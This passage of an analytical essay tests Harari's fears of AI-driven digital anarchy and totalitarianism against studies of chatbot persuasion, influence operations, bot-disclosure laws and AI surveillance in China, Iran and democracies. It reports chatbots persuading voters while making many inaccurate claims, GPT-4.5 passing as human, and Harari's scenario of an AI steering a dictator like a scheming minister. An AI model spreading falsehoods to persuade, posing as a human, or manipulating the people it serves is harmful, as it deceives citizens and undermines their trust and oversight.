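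When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation in those settings, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, so a propagandist could fill a debate with falsehoods without intending to lie.

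In the Nature study, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters in real elections. Two months before the 2024 US vote, about 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional ads tested in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the bots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

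The effects may have been larger abroad because Americans already knew so much about Trump and Harris. Other experiments have found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less well. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect lasted a month. Bots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though Lin's team had told every bot to stick to the facts.

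### From a paid experiment to an election

A 10-point shift on a 100-point scale of support does not mean that 10% of voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still prefers the other candidate. Participants in the experiments had also agreed to take part, and the bot usually had no opponent to answer it. In a real campaign, the other side has bots too, and friends, newspapers and party loyalties pull voters in different directions.

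A bot can persuade only people who are willing to talk to it. In 2023, a reader responding to the economist Pierre Lemieux's reply to Harari on Econlib objected that "Attention is scarce, not text" and asked how a bot would ever get into a conversation with him. David Rand, who worked on both of the December 2025 studies, also calls getting people to talk to a bot a high bar, according to Waldron. If one in a hundred likely Trump voters had talked to the pro-Harris bot, the average shift across all likely Trump voters would have been about 0.04 points.

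This objection is weaker than it used to be. Participants in the Science study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but stayed for seven on average. More important, enormous numbers of people already consult chatbots about homework, health and holidays, so a company that biased its own assistant would already have an audience. Vargiu and Nai therefore ask who controls this capacity to persuade, a question that is easy to miss when studying bots on social media.

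Evidence from recent elections is much less dramatic than the experimental results. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-generated political content from elections in 2024. About half involved no intent to deceive, and they judged that most of the deceptive items would have been cheap to make without AI. Such collections include only cases that somebody noticed, so they would miss a bot that passed as human throughout a campaign.

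AI can still make propaganda easier to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked website that began using a language model to rewrite articles. The site then published more, on a wider range of subjects, and readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and officials felt obliged to deny some of their claims. The Iranian operators had invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranians' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little notice. The officials' denials show that false stories reached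 them, but not that voters believed the stories. OpenAI could also observe what the operators did with its products more easily than what readers thought.

Some candidates use AI openly. *Synthetic political actors* describes several who put a chatbot at the centre of their campaigns, most of whom did badly. One, known as AI Steve, received 179 votes. The exception was the Japanese engineer Takahiro Anno, who won 154,638 votes in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo with a campaign about digital democracy. His party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026. Voters evidently don't reject AI in politics on principle, but they seem to want a human politician alongside it.

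### Losing trust without being persuaded

Digital anarchy remains possible despite the weak evidence of persuasion, because trust could collapse even if bots never changed anybody's vote. People who know that any stranger online might be a machine have a reason to ignore all strangers, including the honest ones. Experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in 2025 give them good grounds for suspicion. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, and they took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a human character.

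Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick found something close to this effect in 2020 when they showed British adults a faked video of Barack Obama. The video left many viewers unsure what to believe, though it did not deceive them, and these viewers trusted news on social media less. Politicians can exploit such doubts. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that American politicians could win back some support by dismissing true reports of a scandal as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but not video.

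Romania shows how suspicion can directly damage an institution. In December 2024 its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services alleged a coordinated TikTok campaign for the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu. Nobody had established how many votes the campaign changed. The court may have been right to act, but Georgescu's opponents could conclude that manipulation had stolen the first round, while his supporters could conclude that the judges had stolen the election by annulling it.

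That is probably the best version of Harari's argument, and it doesn't depend on people forming intimate friendships with bots, but his last step is still unsupported. People who distrust online news might turn to a strongman, but they might also go back to newspapers they know or lose interest in politics.

### AI that helps people agree

The same abilities can improve a debate. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published tests of the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question, and the system drafts a statement that it predicts the group will support. The members criticise the draft and the system revises it. Across the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of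 the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, a statement that everyone can accept may still be false, and these volunteers had come to look for common ground.

Other uses are less developed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes AI replies to toxic users in political Reddit communities. Raters thought replies that drew on a user's history were more likely than generic ones to bring the user back to civil debate, but their ratings don't measure whether users changed their behavior. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes chatbots that explain candidates' positions, but warns that models invent facts and have political biases.

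On a larger scale, Taiwan's vTaiwan process has used Polis, a program that lets people vote on one another's statements but not reply to them, and then shows which statements appeal to otherwise opposed groups. In the 2020 conversation, Tang told Harari about related methods. Anyone could call a free hotline with a problem or an idea about the pandemic, and the government published each pharmacy's mask stock every 30 seconds so that citizens could check the rationing. Tang's standard was rough consensus, an outcome that many people can live with.

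Harari admired this but doubted that it was enough. He replied that if a company or government can manipulate what people feel, collecting their feelings more often will only collect the results of the manipulation. Part of Tang's answer was transparency. Taiwan had told platforms to publish their political advertisements in real time during elections or stop running them. Facebook opened its records, and Google and Twitter stopped taking the ads. No law required this, but the threat of public disapproval worked on large companies with reputations to protect.

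### Banning counterfeit humans

Harari takes his proposed ban on counterfeit humans from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared them to counterfeit money. One forged banknote does little harm, but if forgeries are everywhere, shopkeepers start refusing genuine notes as well. Harari writes that AIs would still be welcome in classrooms and clinics, as long as they identify themselves as AIs.

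The comparison with money fits the danger to trust much better than the danger of persuasion. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants in Lin's experiments knew an AI would try to persuade them and were persuaded anyway. Participants in the Science study also knew. A label would therefore probably not stop a bot from changing opinions, but it would stop a thousand bots from posing as a thousand citizens and making a fringe view look popular, a danger Lemieux raised in reply to the Econlib reader.

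Harari answers the objection that a ban restricts free speech by saying that only humans have that right. This answer is incomplete, because a human usually runs the bot and can claim the right to speak through it. A narrower defence is that requiring a bot to identify itself still lets its owner publish any opinion, and only forbids the owner from inventing people who hold it.

Enforcement is harder. Forgers need special paper and presses, but a persuasive AI model can run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model of this kind about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Platforms could ask every user to prove that they are human, but this would create a register of who says what unless the proof hid the user's identity. Such a register would increase the danger of digital totalitarianism, even as the checks reduced the danger of digital anarchy. Lemieux similarly feared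 that a state with control over AI would turn it against disobedient citizens.

California has prohibited some fake humans since 2019, although Harari says that nobody bothered to outlaw them before AI. Its law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, scheduled to apply from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes deepfakes or AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose this, but the text is exempt if a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

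Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines should matter to a company selling chatbots in Europe but will matter much less to a foreign intelligence service running its own model. Article 50 also applies only to those who build and use AI systems, not to the platforms where the bots post.

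## Observational studies of AI surveillance in authoritarian states

Digital totalitarianism requires a government to collect information about everyone and analyze it. Twentieth-century dictators could do neither fully. In *AI is not all good news for dictators*, an interview with the Romanian site Spotmedia, Harari says that Nicolae Ceaușescu's secret police, the Securitate, had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 civilian informers at its peak and still couldn't follow everyone all the time. Governments could now watch people through phones, cameras and microphones, and use AI to analyze the information.

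Soviet economic planners could not keep up with their information, which Harari considers one reason the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States. AI could turn pooled data into an advantage. He imagines a government that orders its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and share their medical data, which would put it far ahead in medical research of countries that keep such data private.

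This example suits Harari's argument unusually well because people can't change their DNA to please an official. A 1945 argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek suggests that other kinds of information will be harder to centralise. Millions of people each know things about their own machines, customers and neighbourhoods that they may never write down, so a faster central computer can't process that knowledge, whereas prices let people act on it without anyone collecting it.

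### The dictator as puppet

Harari doubts that dictators would be safe with subordinates they cannot frighten, even if the machines worked. He told Spotmedia that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers all had to worry about their own subordinates, and that none of them fell to a democratic revolution. An AI that controls what a ruler hears could steer him as a scheming minister might. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual", whereas in the United States it would also have to get past Congress, the courts, state governors and the press. In *Nexus*, Harari therefore calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

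In 2018 Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", but he later changed his mind about whether it would obey.

Rulers do have a substitute for fear, because developers can retrain a model that gives the wrong answers. Chinese language models such as Qwen, Ernie and DeepSeek usually follow the Communist Party's views, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). A dictator could also set several AIs to watch one another, as dictators have long done with their security agencies. But retraining corrects only the faults that somebody notices, and a ruler who gets all his information from one trusted system would struggle to notice any. The idea of the puppet ruler is plausible, but it still depends on an analogy with courtiers. Researchers have much better evidence about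 what happens when police forces buy AI.

### Prisoners and protests in China

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who cannot tell which citizens hate the regime has to buy off the population with welfare and other public goods. Once surveillance identifies the few who might organise a protest, arresting them is cheaper.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China introduced in phases. The first phase connected population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a train ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 had not. Counties in the prefectures that finished early then spent 3.6% to 11.6% more on public security than the others, depending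 on the statistical model. Their spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly.

The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties had by 2012. Using a US congressional commission's list of 4,531 political detentions between 2006 and 2017, Xu found that a county with the cameras detained about 0.1 more people a year. The average was 0.13, so political arrests almost doubled, though this amounts to about one extra prisoner per county every ten years.

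By 2017 the gap between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police may have arrested most dissidents by then, or that people may have learned to hide. The data don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to Harari's argument because surveillance would have succeeded in the first case and begun to fail in the second.

We also can't tell from arrests whether people protest less. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied this using 9,267 protests, public demands and threats that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts for purchases of facial-recognition AI by police and other security agencies. One contract, in Heilongjiang Province, was for a system covering at least 30 million people. After a quarter with more unrest, local security agencies bought more AI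 and high-resolution cameras.

It is hard to measure whether these purchases worked, because police buy AI where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as though AI caused protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used weather conditions such as rain and thunder, which helped predict whether unrest would break out locally on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. They then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that already had more AI.

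An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's stock of security AI, a fairly large difference between prefectures, reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made a difference.

This is good evidence that AI helps an autocracy keep order, and the link is probably causal. But the reduction applies to weather-dependent unrest, which is only part of the total. The police also chose where to buy AI, so the prefectures with the most AI may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. And the Chinese state controls much of the news that the unrest data come from. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that protests, demands and threats all showed similar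 patterns. They do not think China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

Both studies compare places that share a ruling party, an army and a national censorship system. They can show that more surveillance led to more arrests in a county or less unrest in a prefecture, but not how long the party would last without its cameras. They also cannot show whether complete control is possible, since no place in the data had achieved it.

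### The dictator's dilemma

People who know the state is watching become careful about what they say. The more they fear a ruler, the less he can learn from them or from his own officials, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. Some autocracies therefore run secret opinion polls to learn what the public thinks without letting the public find out.

In a 2022 article for Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace used this dilemma to argue against Harari's 2018 essay. Farrell (2023) summarises their case in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*. Officials distort any statistic that affects their careers, and an algorithm trained on those statistics will reproduce the distortion. Algorithms can reinforce their own errors in a democracy too, but critics there are free to point this out.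 In an autocracy, the errors could keep growing while the ruler believed he had an objective view of the country. Farrell admits that these were "plausibility claims" and credits another political scientist, Eddie Yang, with testing a similar argument.

In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score posts for political sensitivity, and applied it to 10 million posts from Weibo, a platform similar to Twitter. The model became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises. People who censor themselves leave few examples of dissent for a model to learn from, so it misses the dissent that a crisis brings out. Adding more censored posts hardly improved its accuracy, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter did, because people had written more freely there. Free speech abroad can therefore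 make censorship in China more accurate.

Yang's result is compatible with Xu's finding that surveillance helps police identify opponents, because the two concern different tasks. A ticket scanner only has to match an identity number to a police list, which requires no information about anyone's honest opinion, while a censor has to recognise dangerous remarks that nobody has made before. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) draw the same distinction in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, and argue that AI can confirm who a known suspect is far more reliably than it can find unknown suspects among millions of people.

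Their argument depends on dissidents being rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a real threat and that a system classifies 99% of people correctly. In a population of a million, it would catch 99 of the 100 threats, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. Setting a higher threshold would flag fewer innocent people but miss more of the threats.

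Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can solve this problem. They are right that some trade-off will always remain, but better AI could make it much smaller. If the system made a hundredth as many false alarms, it would flag about 100 innocent people in that population, and the police could easily check them all. AI could do much of the checking too. How much false alarms harm a regime also depends on the ruler. Stalin's police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people, and his regime survived.

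Better models may also weaken Yang's result, which dates from 2023. A language model trained on a great deal of uncensored Chinese should miss fewer new puns than a classifier trained only on Weibo. It also isn't clear how much a dictatorship needs to know about public opinion. A commenter on Farrell's post pointed out that the Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without especially good information about it.

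### Censorship since 2025

In September 2025, a live microphone at a military parade in Beijing picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that when a user of the messaging service WeChat privately sent a colleague a joke about Xi and immortality, the message disappeared from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. The evidence is anecdotal, though another user tried the same phrase with the same result. No twentieth-century censor could have intercepted private jokes on that scale.

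People still do much of the work of surveillance, so regimes have not quite reached the future Harari describes, in which a Ceaușescu has no need of millions of analysts. Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, writes that AI scans posts and human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases. Leaked documents about the surveillance technology that China exports describe AI flagging suspicious internet traffic and analysts deciding what to do about it. Beraja and colleagues found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, but that more of the new recruits went to desk jobs.

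Control also remains expensive. A Taiwanese defence institute that Law cites put China's spending on domestic "stability maintenance" at 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019, more than the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Law hopes that a slowing economy will strain this system and that protesters will keep inventing expressions that AI has never seen. Both are possible, but cheaper and more capable AI would make them less likely.

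Chatbots give censors a way to suppress facts without having to find and delete posts, because a company that trains a chatbot can keep a fact out of its answers from the start. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported in December 2025 that AI safety in China includes making sure that AI serves "core socialist values" and political stability. *China using AI as ‘precision instrument’ of censorship and repression* (2026), which summarises the report, adds that China is exporting its techniques. Truex, in *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, describes a more optimistic view that chatbots could undermine dictatorships because they are hard to censor.

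### Iran's cameras and China's social credit

Harari often cites Iran as a place where digital totalitarianism has begun. He told Spotmedia that facial-recognition cameras can identify a woman driving without a hijab and that the regime immediately punishes her, for example by confiscating her car. The cameras exist, but enforcement is less automatic than he describes. Iranian police said in 2023 that they would text the car's owner a warning before impounding the car. Police also rely on people to report violations through an official app called Nazer, which lets officers and approved volunteers report a car by its number plate.

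According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, Iranian women continued to appear in public without the hijab despite the cameras, and in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. *Nexus* warns that AI could "make resistance almost impossible". In Iran, AI made resistance riskier for individual women, but the government resorted to armed force when millions resisted together.

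In *State surveillance and collective dissent*, Nandong uses a theoretical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear, but can also give citizens a chance to coordinate if they have access to public information.

China's social credit system is a weaker example of total surveillance. China has no single national score for every citizen, though journalists have often described the system that way. The government published a plan for the system in 2014, and since then ministries, courts and cities have run separate schemes, many of them aimed at companies. The Supreme People's Court keeps the best-known blacklist, which names people who have not obeyed court judgments, often by failing to pay a debt. People on the list cannot buy plane tickets or travel on high-speed trains. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, have given residents points for good behaviour. These schemes can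 be harsh and unfair, but most of them are ordinary record-keeping that needs little AI.

China's health codes came closer to what Harari fears. During the pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on a person's phone could determine whether they were allowed to travel or even leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that in 2022 officials in Henan Province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their missing money. Misuse of the codes added to the anger behind demonstrations that November, when people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the pandemic controls. The government abandoned many of the restrictions on 7 December. It also detained some of the protesters.

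### Surveillance by democracies

Harari's main example of such a system in 2018 came from a democracy, Israel, which he said had created "a working prototype for a total-surveillance regime" in the occupied West Bank. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" Facebook's software mistranslated this as "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him before they discovered the mistake. Palestinians in the West Bank cannot vote in Israeli elections, so the case shows what a democracy can do to people who have no vote in it, but is weaker evidence of what its own citizens would accept.

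The political scientist Larry Diamond similarly warned in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019) of a "postmodern totalitarianism", vividly illustrated by China's surveillance projects, and of the challenges that the same technologies pose for democracies.

Companies in democracies sell some of the surveillance equipment. The export deals that Beraja and colleagues collected include a Huawei surveillance project in Laos, a German company's security system for a bridge between Hong Kong and mainland China, and Israeli software for Brazil's federal police. Chinese political prisoners have sued the American company Cisco over networking hardware used in the Golden Shield. Repression at home can also help China's exporters. Companies that won a security contract after local unrest produced about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

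Democracies differ from China mainly in that public exposure of surveillance can lead to limits on it. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and in 2015 Congress curtailed the practice. Xu contrasts this change with the steady growth of surveillance in dictatorships. Courts can also set limits. Moscow police used facial recognition in the metro to find Nikolay Glukhin, who had staged a solo demonstration in 2019, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that they had violated his privacy. Russia had already left the court's jurisdiction, but the precedent applies in the countries that remain.

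In 2026 the US government and the AI company Anthropic disputed whether a supplier could set limits too. Anthropic asked for assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood. Such terms offer citizens little protection if a government can punish a company for insisting on them. The limits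 will then have to come from legislatures and courts, as they did after Snowden.
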